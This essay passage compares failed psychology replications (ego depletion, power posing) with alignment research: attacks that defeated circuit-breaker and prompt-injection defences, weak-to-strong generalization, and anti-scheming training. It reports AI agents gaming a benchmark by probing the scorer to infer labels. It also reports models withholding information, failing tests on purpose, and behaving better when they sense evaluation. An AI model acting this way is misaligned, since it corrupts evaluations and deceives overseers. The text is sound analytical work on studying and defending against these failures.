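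Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a safeguard that, like RMU, works by changing a model's activations. The training is supposed to divert the model's activations when it begins a harmful answer, so that it can't continue. In one test, they supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, and the protected model's activations soon diverged sharply from the original model's. They concluded that the method had its intended effect on the activations, and suggested that a probe could detect the divergence and stop the output.

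They also claimed it was highly robust to unconstrained attacks on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. An attacker who has the weights can set these numbers directly, including to values that match no token. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the evaluation and reached an attack success rate of 100%, which they report as an increase of more than 80% over the original result.

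The 2018 survey by Athalye and colleagues had described a warning sign for this situation. If attackers can change an image without limit, every useful classifier should fail, so an unlimited attack that doesn't reach 100% success is probably faulty. They wrote that rule for image classifiers, but the reasoning seems to apply to embeddings as well.

Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that their result may not transfer directly to the attackers that language models usually face. A person who can only type can't set embeddings, so circuit breakers could fail completely against embedding attacks and still make a hosted chatbot safer. That narrower claim would be sound, and researchers can test it with ordinary text attacks. It would not rebut Schwinn and Geisler's result, though, because Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness to embedding attacks. The narrower claim is also of little use for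 a model with public weights, since the attacker can set the embeddings or remove the safeguard by fine-tuning.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) extended this kind of survey to language models. It used stronger adaptive attacks to get past twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The developers of a broken defence can say, as Papernot and McDaniel said of distillation, that it stopped the attacks known at the time. That is little reassurance for a safeguard in use, because real attackers also choose their method after the defender has chosen the defence.

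## Failed replications in psychology: ego depletion and power posing

When an attack breaks a defence, researchers tend to move on to a newer defence, so the narrower claim that remains often goes untested. Psychologists have tested several such claims. In the 2010s, large replications of earlier studies failed to reproduce some of the field's best-known findings. Supporters then described a fairer test or said which part of the finding they still believed, and researchers checked whether they were right. Ego depletion and power posing are two of the best-documented cases. In both, something survived, but it was smaller than the original claim and arguably different from it.

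### Ego depletion

In *Ego depletion* (1998), Roy Baumeister and three colleagues introduced the idea that self-control, choice and other acts of will draw on a common resource, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. In their first experiment, some students had to eat radishes while chocolates sat in front of them. These students then gave up on unsolvable puzzles after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for students who had been allowed the chocolates.

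Psychologists often report such results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. *Ego Depletion and Self-Control*, an appendix to a later review, lists the radish experiment with 44 participants and a d of 1.79, a very large effect for five minutes of resisting chocolate. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the comparison group would outlast a randomly chosen radish eater about 90% of the time.

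Hundreds of experiments followed. In *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010), Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and two colleagues pooled the published ones. Hagger recalls in *Developing an open science ‘mindset’* that they did this because they had trouble producing the effect in their own laboratory, while many others apparently had none. Across 198 experiments and 10,782 participants, the average effect size was d = 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.67).

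Journals prefer positive results, so an average of published studies can be far too high. Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, applied statistical corrections to the same data and found very strong signs of this bias. After correction, the effect was no different from zero. Supporters of ego depletion disputed a later analysis by Carter's team. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* objects that the analysis discarded most of the relevant published studies in favour of unpublished work from a few investigators, and notes that its broadest estimate was still 0.43. These corrections depend on assumptions about studies nobody has seen, so a large new experiment was a better way to settle the matter.

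Hagger and Chatzisarantis organised a replication of the ego-depletion effect and reported it in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). They preregistered it, meaning they publicly recorded the method and analysis beforehand. In 23 laboratories, 2,141 people did one of two versions of a computer task and then a second task that measured self-control. In the demanding version, they had to judge whether each word on the screen contained an "e" not next to another vowel. The average effect size (d) was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

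### The objection to the task

Baumeister and Vohs (2016), who had worked on the theory together for years, replied in *Misguided effort with elusive implications* that the replication had not tested ego depletion. In the usual pencil-and-paper version of the task, people first cross out every "e" on a page until it becomes a habit, and only then get the complicated rules. The computer version skipped the first stage, so Baumeister and Vohs thought participants had no impulse to override. Participants also reported that the task was frustrating but not tiring, which is unusual.

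This reply is weakened because Baumeister and Vohs had approved the task. Baumeister had first suggested several established procedures, but the organisers needed a computerised task that would work in any language. He and Vohs then passed on a task that Chandra Sripada and two colleagues had published in 2014. They say that neither of their laboratories had ever used it, and that by approving it they meant only that the organisers could go ahead. But they also admit they had thought ego depletion was robust enough to overcome any weakness in the method. That admission is the best available record of what they believed before the results came in, and it shows that they held the broad claim.

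Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) replied in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, a commentary with nearly the same title as the critique it answers. They argued that participants still had to suppress an urge to respond to every "e", and that an earlier published experiment had also left out the habit stage. They added that 22 of the 23 laboratories had predicted an effect, so few of the replicators were sceptics. Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory took part, similarly wrote that the experts had signed off on the replication because they thought it was a fair test, in a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Replication crisis in psychology part four* (2016).

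Even if Baumeister and Vohs were right about the task, their argument undercut the claim that ego depletion is a general effect. Collins, in *Failure to replicate*, quotes a writer who points out that supporters had often cited the wide range of settings in which it appeared, from chocolate and radishes to word games and buying soap. If moving from paper to a keyboard is enough to remove the effect, it is much less general than those examples suggested.

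Baumeister and Vohs accepted that the burden of proof was now on believers in ego depletion. They promised a new preregistered test in many laboratories, with tasks that really involved self-control, and stated the result they expected. This was much better than simply rejecting the replication, because critics could hold them to their prediction.

### The test that supporters designed

Vohs kept the promise with *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). Experts on ego depletion nominated suitable tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work. Thirty-six laboratories then tested 3,531 people, each laboratory using whichever of two procedures it preferred.

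In one procedure, everyone crossed out every "e" for seven minutes, which built the habit missing from the 2016 version. Half then switched to the complicated rules while the other half carried on as before. Afterwards, everyone tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen, two of which were impossible to trace that way. In the other procedure, people wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and half of them had to avoid words containing "A" or "N". Everyone then answered questions that call for careful estimation, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

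The overall effect was d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30, the size Vohs and colleagues had specified in advance. Depleted participants gave up on the puzzles about 27 seconds sooner, out of roughly 17 minutes, whereas the radish eaters in 1998 had given up more than ten minutes sooner.

This result is unlikely to be due to the tasks being too easy, because people in the depletion groups rated the first task as much more effortful than the control groups did (d = 1.64). The difference in effort was far larger for the writing task than for crossing out letters (3.09 against 0.46), but the effect on later performance was smaller (0.01 against 0.12). If effort uses up a resource, the writing task should have had the larger effect, though the two procedures also measured self-control differently.

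Supporters can argue more plausibly that the tasks didn't tire participants enough, since they raised fatigue only slightly (d = 0.24). In an exploratory analysis, the depletion effect was larger among people who said the first task had tired them more. But participants gave these ratings after the second task, so those who had struggled with it may have remembered the first as more tiring. People who tire easily may also differ from other participants in ways that affect the result.

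Vohs and colleagues had strict exclusion rules, covering participants who made too many errors or used their phones, for example, and these removed 30% of the sample. When they included everyone, d rose from 0.06 to 0.08 and became statistically significant, though the two estimates are practically the same. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister calls the study's results perfectly mixed and says that an editor made the researchers bury the successful analysis in a supplement. That seems unfair to the editor, because the researchers had chosen the exclusions beforehand to make sure the manipulation worked, and the point of preregistration is to put the planned analysis first.

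The study's main conclusion is that depletion is "not as reliable or robust as previously assumed". Vohs and colleagues had preregistered that wording for a nonsignificant result, so they had little opportunity to soften it later.

### A longer task, and a different claim

The narrower claim that a longer first task produces ego depletion has found some support. When Hagger and Chatzisarantis defended their replication in 2016, they said they still thought ego depletion was real and resembled ordinary mental fatigue, and that the length of the first task deserved study because it had made a difference in their 2010 review. *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,078 people in 14 samples with a first task that lasted 30 to 40 minutes. Participants had to look away from things that appeared suddenly on a screen, which takes constant effort. They then did a task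 in which they had to hold back a habitual key press. The effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, with no sign that it varied between samples by more than chance.

| Evidence | Participants | Cohen's d | Chance that a rested person outperforms a depleted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radish experiment, 1998 | 44 | 1.79 | 90% |
| Published experiments, 2010 | 10,782 | 0.62 | 67% |
| 23 laboratories, 2016 | 2,141 | 0.04 | 51% |
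| 36 laboratories, 2021 | 3,531 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 14 samples with a longer task, 2025 | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59 to 60% |

The last column assumes normally distributed scores. The 2021 estimate leaves out the excluded participants.

Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, finds the new result about as convincing as psychology gets, although he has spent years criticising the theory. But he argues that it confirms fatigue, not ego depletion. The theory held that a few minutes of self-control could use up a special resource, and the title of at least one paper stated that this was not just fatigue. Researchers have studied fatigue for over a century and know that it builds up over long periods of effort. He concludes that the vast majority of the thousand or so earlier experiments, which used short tasks, remain discredited.

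Hagger and Chatzisarantis had pointed out that the tasks in the 2016 replication were about as long as those in many of the experiments that had reported an effect. If short tasks don't deplete people, those positive results need another explanation, and selective publication is the obvious one. Anyone who narrows the claim to long tasks therefore has to give up most of the evidence that made the broad claim famous.

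Baumeister does not accept this. He agrees that ego depletion is a kind of fatigue and that short tasks are a problem, but he presents the 2025 result as settling the original question. He calls ego depletion perhaps the best-replicated finding in social psychology, counting hundreds of earlier studies in its favour. When researchers don't find the effect, he says, it is mainly because they didn't deplete their participants. That could be a sound objection if there were an agreed way to tell whether someone is depleted before looking at how they perform, but without one, no failure can count against the theory.

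### Power posing

Power posing started with far fewer studies than ego depletion but reached a much larger audience. In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap had 42 people hold two poses for a minute each, either expansive poses, which take up a lot of space, or contractive ones. In a passage quoted by Clear Admit, they reported that the expansive group had more testosterone, less of the stress hormone cortisol, stronger feelings of power and more tolerance for risk, and that the contractive group showed the opposite. In a 2012 TED talk that tens of millions of people have watched, Cuddy said such poses could "significantly change the way your life unfolds" (quoted in Fortune, 2016).

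Eva Ranehill and five colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 participants, who held each pose for three minutes. They again found that people in expansive poses felt more powerful, but found no effect on hormones or risk-taking.

In September 2016 Carney posted a statement, which Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author* reprints, saying that she no longer believed the effects were real and discouraged others from studying them. She also disclosed details of the original experiment that outsiders could not have known. The team had tested about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the risk-taking result along the way. They had asked many questions about feelings of power and reported the ones that worked. They had calculated the p-value for risk-taking in two ways, getting 0.052 and 0.05, and reported the smaller. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as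 strong as the one observed if there is no effect, and psychologists usually call anything below 0.05 significant.

Checking the data repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If there is no effect, a single test gives a significant result 5% of the time. Someone who tests at four evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will get one about 13% of the time. Carney's checks were closer together, so her rate would have been somewhat lower, but she also had other choices to make that could have raised it.

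She also noticed a flaw in the design. Participants learned whether they had won the gamble, and winning can raise testosterone. Only people who gambled could win, so even if the testosterone result was real, winning may have caused it, rather than the pose.

### Felt power and postural feedback

Cuddy responded to the same evidence by shifting her claim from hormones to feelings. In *The State of the Science*, her current defence, she accepts that the hormone results did not replicate and says that nobody now has enough evidence for any hormonal claim. She describes the feeling of power as the central psychological finding, and the evidence for it is good. A 2017 meta-analysis of six preregistered studies found very strong evidence that expansive poses make people feel more powerful than contractive ones. Carney co-wrote an article that described this result as surprising. Carney's 2016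 statement had rejected effects on "internal or psychological outcomes", which would include feelings, so Cuddy is right that the statement went too far on this point, or at least that Carney has since co-written an article that doesn't fit it.

Felt power was one of the results in 2010, so Cuddy didn't invent the narrow claim afterwards. But calling felt power "central" is a problem, because the original abstract stressed that the effects of posture went beyond thoughts and feelings, to physiology and behaviour. Cuddy says that an editor had the team drop a separate study of felt power because the effect was already so well established. Felt power was therefore the least novel part of the paper, and a talk about it would have been much less popular. TED has also narrowed its account of the talk. It says on its corrections page, *Amy Cuddy's "Your body language may shape who you are"*, that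 Cuddy suggested power posing "could boost feelings of confidence".

In 2018, Cuddy, Jack Schultz and Nathan Fosse defended a claim about "postural feedback", the effect of posture on the person holding it. They were responding to *Power Posing* (Simmons and Simonsohn, 2017), which had used a p-curve to analyse 34 published studies and found no support for an effect. A p-curve shows how significant p-values are distributed across a set of studies. If the effect is real, most of them should be very small. If there is no effect, values between 0.04 and 0.05 should be as common as values below 0.01. Cuddy and her colleagues analysed 55 studies, including those 34, and found clear support, especially for effects on emotion and self-evaluation. *Outliers* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2017), by Simmons, Simonsohn and a colleague, explained that the two analyses disagreed because they covered different data.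 The British Psychological Society noted that the new analysis did not support claims about behaviour, such as taking more risks or doing better in a job interview.

"Postural feedback" is also a broader term than "power posing", and the difference affects the practical advice. Most of the studies compared an expansive pose with a contractive one and had no neutral group. *A Negative Effect of a Contractive Pose is not Evidence* objects that such a study can't show whether standing tall helps or hunching over hurts. Cuddy reports that in a 2022 meta-analysis of 73 studies, the difference seemed to come more from contractive postures. She calls this a refinement, but it is a large one. The talk advised people to adopt an expansive pose before a stressful event, and if a neutral posture does nearly as well, that advice should be narrowed to not slumping.

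The British Psychological Society had expected further refinement, and by 2026 Cuddy was again claiming that power posing affects behaviour. She argues that gambling was only one narrow measure of a broader tendency to approach challenges, and that effects on this tendency are consistent. Lakens (2026), in *Evaluating Dr. Cuddy’s Claim*, checked the studies she cites. She says that one of them partially found an effect on risk-taking, but it reports no difference between the poses. A brain-activity study that she presents as supportive found a difference in the opposite direction from its hypothesis. Another cited paper does not appear to exist. Lakens acknowledges that he is one of the "methods guys" she blames for the idea that power posing was debunked, but readers can check all three points.

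Even reports of felt power may reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenter hopes to hear. Lakens gives the average effect on self-reports as 0.37, and notes that it is larger in studies without a cover story. His best example is a study of 108 German schoolchildren who posed for 60 seconds. Those in expansive poses were more likely to choose a picture showing a good relationship with their teacher. They had not met the teacher between posing and choosing, so the pose can't have improved the relationship. He concludes that the children must have been responding to what they thought the experimenter wanted. This is a little too firm, because a better mood might also have affected their answers. But the 2017 meta-analysis fits his explanation, since its evidence was only moderate among participants who had never heard of power posing.

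### The hidden-moderator defence

Baumeister's complaint about the task is one version of a general defence. When a replication fails, supporters of the effect can say that some unmeasured moderator differed between the two studies. A moderator is anything that changes the size of an effect, such as the participants' culture or the wording of the instructions. Because this defence is always possible, it is more useful to ask how often it turns out to be true.

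In 2016, Jay Van Bavel and three colleagues used a project that had repeated 100 published psychology studies to test whether findings that depend on context are harder to replicate. Raters who didn't know which findings had replicated judged how much each was likely to depend on time, place and culture. Findings rated as more dependent on context replicated less often, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

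Yoel Inbar replied that the correlation between context dependence and failed replication could simply reflect differences between fields. Raters thought social psychology depended more on context than cognitive psychology did. Social psychology also replicated less often, in about 25% of cases against 50%, but that might have been for other reasons, such as smaller samples or more surprising hypotheses. Within each field, the correlation almost disappeared. Van Bavel's team answered that context dependence might be why the fields replicate at different rates, in which case adjusting for field hides its effect. The hundred studies aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

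Many Labs 2, published in 2018, repeated 28 findings with about 15,000 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half replicated. If hidden moderators explained the failures, a failed effect should have appeared strongly at some sites and not at others. Most of the variation between sites occurred among the largest effects, and only one of the effects that averaged close to zero varied significantly between sites. Results from the 36 laboratories that tested ego depletion in 2021 also varied little more than would be expected by chance.

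This evidence has a gap, because comparing sites can't detect a problem that every site shares, such as bad instructions. Baumeister and Vohs said the 2016 task had this kind of problem. Many Labs 5 (2020) tested this type of objection by revisiting ten replications from the earlier project whose methods the original authors had not endorsed. Critics had noticed that endorsed replications succeeded nearly four times as often as those without an endorsement. Experts revised and reviewed each method before data collection, and several laboratories ran the old and new versions side by side. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old methods and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

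So experts' objections to a failed replication are usually a poor guide to what would make it succeed. Ten studies are too few to show that the objections are always wrong, and one suggested moderator, the length of the ego-depletion task, did matter. That case differs from the others because people had named the moderator years earlier and someone then varied it in a new experiment.

### Two remedies

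Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed in 2017 that every empirical paper include a statement of constraints on generality. In it, researchers would specify which people, materials and procedures they expect the finding to hold for and why, and then state that they have no reason to think it depends on anything else. A failed replication then counts against the claim if it was run within those limits, and otherwise shows only that the claim doesn't extend that far.

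Such a statement would have helped with ego depletion. Researchers writing one would have had to say whether five minutes was long enough, whether a computer task would do, and whether people must form a habit first. They couldn't have listed a moderator they hadn't thought of, but the closing sentence would have committed them to treating any unlisted factor as a surprise. Lists of limitations in machine-learning papers usually do less. Researchers could still protect themselves by limiting the claim to very narrow conditions, but they would then have to explain why anyone outside a single laboratory should care.

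The Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Julia Rohrer and colleagues reported in 2021, grew out of an online discussion of Carney's statement. Thirteen psychologists explained in writing why they no longer trusted one of their own published findings. The reason had to be a problem in their own method or reasoning, so a failed replication by someone else was not enough. In an accompanying survey of 315 researchers, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but few had said so publicly. The sample was probably not representative, since people with something to report may have been more likely to answer.

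Statements like these are valuable because authors know things that critics can't discover. Nobody could have worked out from the 2010 paper how many times the team had checked its results. In alignment research, Redwood's follow-up on its injury classifier similarly disclosed that the classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples.

### What carries over to alignment research

The most useful precedent is probably the offer Baumeister and Vohs made in 2016. Supporters who think a test was unfair can name a fair one, state the result they expect and run it with people who disagree. Redwood named the changes it thought would have helped its classifier, but doesn't appear to have tried them. Vohs and colleagues also fixed the wording of their conclusion before they knew the result, and an alignment team could do that with almost no extra work.

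When someone blames a failed replication on hidden moderators, alignment researchers can test that explanation more directly than psychologists can. A critic can download the same weights and run the same code, whereas no psychologist can retest the students of 1998. Deeb and Roger did this when they recovered knowledge from the RMU model that its developers had released. Identical code doesn't guarantee identical results, since Qi's team found random variation between runs of TAR, but critics can account for that variation by running the code more times.

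The comparison has other limits. Ego depletion is a claim about how people work, whereas an alignment method is something its developers can improve. It therefore makes sense to call a method a first step, provided that its developers test the improved version separately. Models also change much faster than people do. A failure to find ego depletion in students in 2016 is good evidence about students in 1998, but a probe that fails on one language model may work on its successor, or the reverse, so neither a failure nor a success stays informative for long.

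Safeguards also differ from psychological effects in that attackers try to defeat them. In the 2016 ego depletion replication, only three of the 23 laboratories found an effect that differed from zero, one of them in the wrong direction, and it was reasonable to average over all of them. For a safeguard such as TAR, an average over attacks can hide the ones that work. Many Labs 2 suggests that psychologists can usually ignore moderators nobody has measured, but the developers of a defence can't, because attackers will look for them.

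## Weak-to-strong generalization and limitations stated in advance

Many alignment papers already have a limitations section, whereas psychologists had to be asked to state the constraints on their findings. Some alignment papers also list disanalogies, the differences between an experiment and the future situation it stands for. If a method later fails, it seems unfair to accuse its developers of overclaiming, but only if they named the limit that turned out to matter and their main claims respected it.

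*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives one of the clearer lists of disanalogies in the field. Collin Burns, who had joined OpenAI by then, included the caveats in the paper itself. He had left the most important caveats to his CCS paper, published a year earlier, to a companion post.

### Supervising a stronger model

People will struggle to judge the work of models much more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues studied a version of this problem that they could already test, with a small language model in place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. To measure how well the large model could have done, they fine-tuned another copy of it on correct answers.

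The student could simply learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. The hope is that it already knows how to do the task from its original training, known as pretraining, so that the labels only have to indicate which task to do. If the student then outperforms its supervisor, that is weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

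If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still get 20% of the answers wrong, as the ceiling model does. The measure is unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the ceiling were 62%, a single percentage point of noise in the student's accuracy would change the PGR by 0.5.

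| Task | PGR from training on the weak labels | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, such as sentiment and commonsense reasoning | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest students | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, for the weakest supervisor and the largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 0.4 when the gap between the models was small | Higher when a series of intermediate models passed the labels up, especially for larger students |
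| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 higher after extra training on the conversations without the preferences |

The large improvement on the language datasets came from an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. In a simple version, the training target is a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's current answer, with the student's answer rounded to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. With equal weights, the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, so the student can keep answering "no". This helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

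The third row of the table matters most for alignment, because RLHF relies on a reward model to predict people's preferences. Burns and colleagues themselves concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

### What the paper said it had not shown

In the introduction, Burns and colleagues describe their methods as proofs of concept "rather than practical solutions we recommend deploying today", and add that none works consistently in all settings. They then name two disanalogies and explain why each could make their results look too good.

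The first limitation is that future models may find it easier to imitate their supervisors' errors. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. But these students had no training in predicting what a small language model would say, whereas pretraining on human writing teaches a model a great deal about what people would say. A superhuman model with human supervisors might therefore learn to give the answers a person would give. The ELK report, which Burns and colleagues cite, calls such a model a human simulator.

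The other disanalogy is that the pretraining data contains human supervision. It probably includes questions much like those in the science dataset, along with their answers, so the weak labels may only have to elicit something people wrote down. No one will have written down superhuman knowledge, so it may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues ran a limited test of this by having AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a newer network that had learned from images without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet.

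These caveats are unusually good, but they are missing from the most widely read parts of the work. The abstract of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as published at a leading conference in 2024, says the method is far from recovering a strong model's full capabilities. But it mentions neither disanalogy, and its one example of success is from the language datasets. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), says near the top that a GPT-2-level model can elicit "most of GPT‑4’s capabilities", which was true of the language datasets. Further down, OpenAI concedes that the method doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data and mentions the first disanalogy but not the second. In a preview talk five days earlier, Burns had introduced the work as "a new research direction for solving alignment", which is ambitious but doesn't claim a result.

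### Which later failures were inside the limits

In 2024, the research group EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with public models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. Most attempts to increase the effect failed, including retraining on the student's own labels and using probes to filter out bad labels. The confidence term helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant.

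All of this falls within the limits Burns and colleagues stated. They had said that no method worked everywhere, and they had found little benefit from the confidence term at roughly these model sizes. EleutherAI also pointed out that even if a model generalises well, someone has to verify that it has, which requires a more reliable source of truth than ordinary human supervision. The 2023 paper had listed how to estimate a student's errors without correct labels as an open question.

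*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (August 2025) proves, within its own framework, that training on weak labels does not give a consistent estimator, meaning one that approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows. This result was also less surprising because Burns and colleagues had already written that, with unlimited data, a student trained only to fit the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. Their method depends on stopping training before that happens.

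Burns and colleagues had drawn the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test data from the same source. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained the supervisor on ordinary photographs and then had it label corrupted ones. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor. Human supervisors could easily be in the same position, for example a radiologist labelling scans from an unfamiliar machine. As a remedy, Jeon and colleagues propose using several weak supervisors and learning during training how much to trust each one.

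Neither of the two named disanalogies covers this. The 2023 paper also includes a more general sentence, that weak models may make different types of errors from those humans will make. That sentence would cover almost any failure, so counting it as a prior caveat for this one would be generous. The result refutes the unqualified statement in the paper's introduction that strong pretrained models "naturally generalize beyond their weak supervisors", but not the original experiments, which had no such shift.

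Some later results are better than readers might have expected from the caveats. Burns and colleagues had mostly tested classification and wanted others to try more complicated tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) reports that the effect also holds on interactive tasks, where a model takes a series of actions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that AI agents nearly closed the gap on predicting chat preferences, the kind of task on which the original methods had done worst. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after a further five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.93, used a CCS probe to help decide which weak labels to trust.

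The 0.97 should be discounted somewhat. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains that the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set was in effect part of the development process. Some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it disqualified the cheating it detected. The best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and another method worked on mathematics but made results on code worse.

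When the team tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The announcement calls the method the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The team suspects it set up this trial badly. That may be right, since the team tried only one simple way of getting the model's preferences.

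All of these experiments still used a model as the weak supervisor, so they provide little evidence about the first disanalogy, whether a very capable student would imitate human errors. Burns and colleagues had suggested testing this directly by having 8- and 9-year-old children supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results looked similar.

### Training models not to scheme

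In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a method for reducing scheming, with an even more specific caveat. A scheming model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measures this through covert actions, which it defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. For example, a model might fail a test on purpose because it has read that its developers won't release a model that does too well.

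The training teaches a model to read and reason about written rules, such as a ban on covert actions, before it acts. The two organisations then tested it on 26 evaluations that different researchers had built separately from the training tasks.

| | o3, before and after | o4-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13%, 0.4% | 8.7%, 0.3% |
| Samples in which the model's reasoning mentions being evaluated | 2.3%, 4.5% | 0.9%, 5.5% |

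The second row is the reason for the main caveat. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warns that the models may behave better partly because they notice they are being tested. To check this, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being evaluated and rarer when they added them.

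If both rows describe the same tests, openly stated suspicion can account for at most about 4.5 points of o3's 12.6-point improvement, because o3 mentioned an evaluation in only 4.5% of samples after training. For o4-mini, the limit is about 5.5 of 8.4 points. A model could also suspect a test without writing it down, which these figures can't rule out.

OpenAI put the caveat in the same paragraph as the thirtyfold reduction and predicted from it that models may scheme more in realistic situations that don't look like tests. It also reported that on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, but the caveat would lead a reader to expect a smaller reduction here.

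The two organisations also disclosed what they hadn't tried. They gave one model a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. The training mostly suppressed that goal, although further probing still brought it out. But they did not make the model resist the training, as a capable schemer might. Apollo Research concluded that the method as studied is "not sufficient for future models".

The weakest point is OpenAI's wording. The company defines covert actions as a proxy for scheming, but later in the same post it writes that o3's "scheming propensity" fell from 13% to 0.4%. eWeek's *AI Might 'Scheme' Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* also reported the figures as a fall in scheming. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine alignment* was more careful and listed the models' awareness of being tested among its key points.

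Tangermann, in *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users*, made the opposite mistake from eWeek. OpenAI had warned that training against scheming could teach a model to scheme more covertly. The article's headline says that OpenAI realised it was doing this, and its opening says the efforts "backfired". The study showed only that this effect was difficult to rule out. A specific caveat can therefore be misread as a finding, but that is hardly a reason to leave it out.

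The question behind the caveat is still open. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes a July 2026 study of whether visible misbehaviour is falling because models are becoming aligned or because they are getting better at whatever they think their grader rewards. The study found that the reinforcement learning used for production models increases reward-seeking. This makes the second explanation harder to dismiss, though the study didn't test the 2025 method.

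### What limitations sections usually contain

Both papers are probably much better than average at stating their limitations. In a 2007 survey of 400 papers, mostly from leading scientific journals, John Ioannidis found that only 17% used any word for limitations when discussing their own work. Very few did so in the abstract.

Limitations sections have become more common since then, but they don't always include the limits that matter. Beth Clarke, Sarah Schiavone and Simine Vazire examined 440 short articles in social and personality psychology from 2010 to 2020. The most common limitation, reported in about 52% of articles, was that the findings might not apply to other people or settings. Problems with the statistics were the least common, at about 17%. Yet during that decade psychologists learned that small samples and flexible analysis had produced many of their false positives. Carney's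 disclosures about power posing concerned these statistical problems.

Machine-learning researchers have similar difficulties. For *REAL ML* (2022), Jessie Smith and four colleagues worked with 30 researchers to develop exercises for finding and describing a project's limitations. They concluded that the field lacks well-developed norms for doing so. Some obstacles were practical, and the exercises can help with those. Others were cultural, including the fear that reviewers would reject a paper because of a weakness it admitted.

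Rink Hoekstra and Simine Vazire argued in 2021 that the fear of being punished for admitting limitations reflects real incentives, since scientists praise intellectual humility but journals don't reward it. They wanted authors to put limitations where readers will see them and let them affect the conclusions, and they thought reviewers were best placed to encourage this. Since 2021, NeurIPS has had a checklist that asks about limitations, and it instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about them. The main computational linguistics conference made a limitations section compulsory in 2023. It is less clear how often reviewers punish candour, because most of the evidence is about what researchers expect to happen. Finding out would require comparing reviews of papers that differ only in how much they admit.

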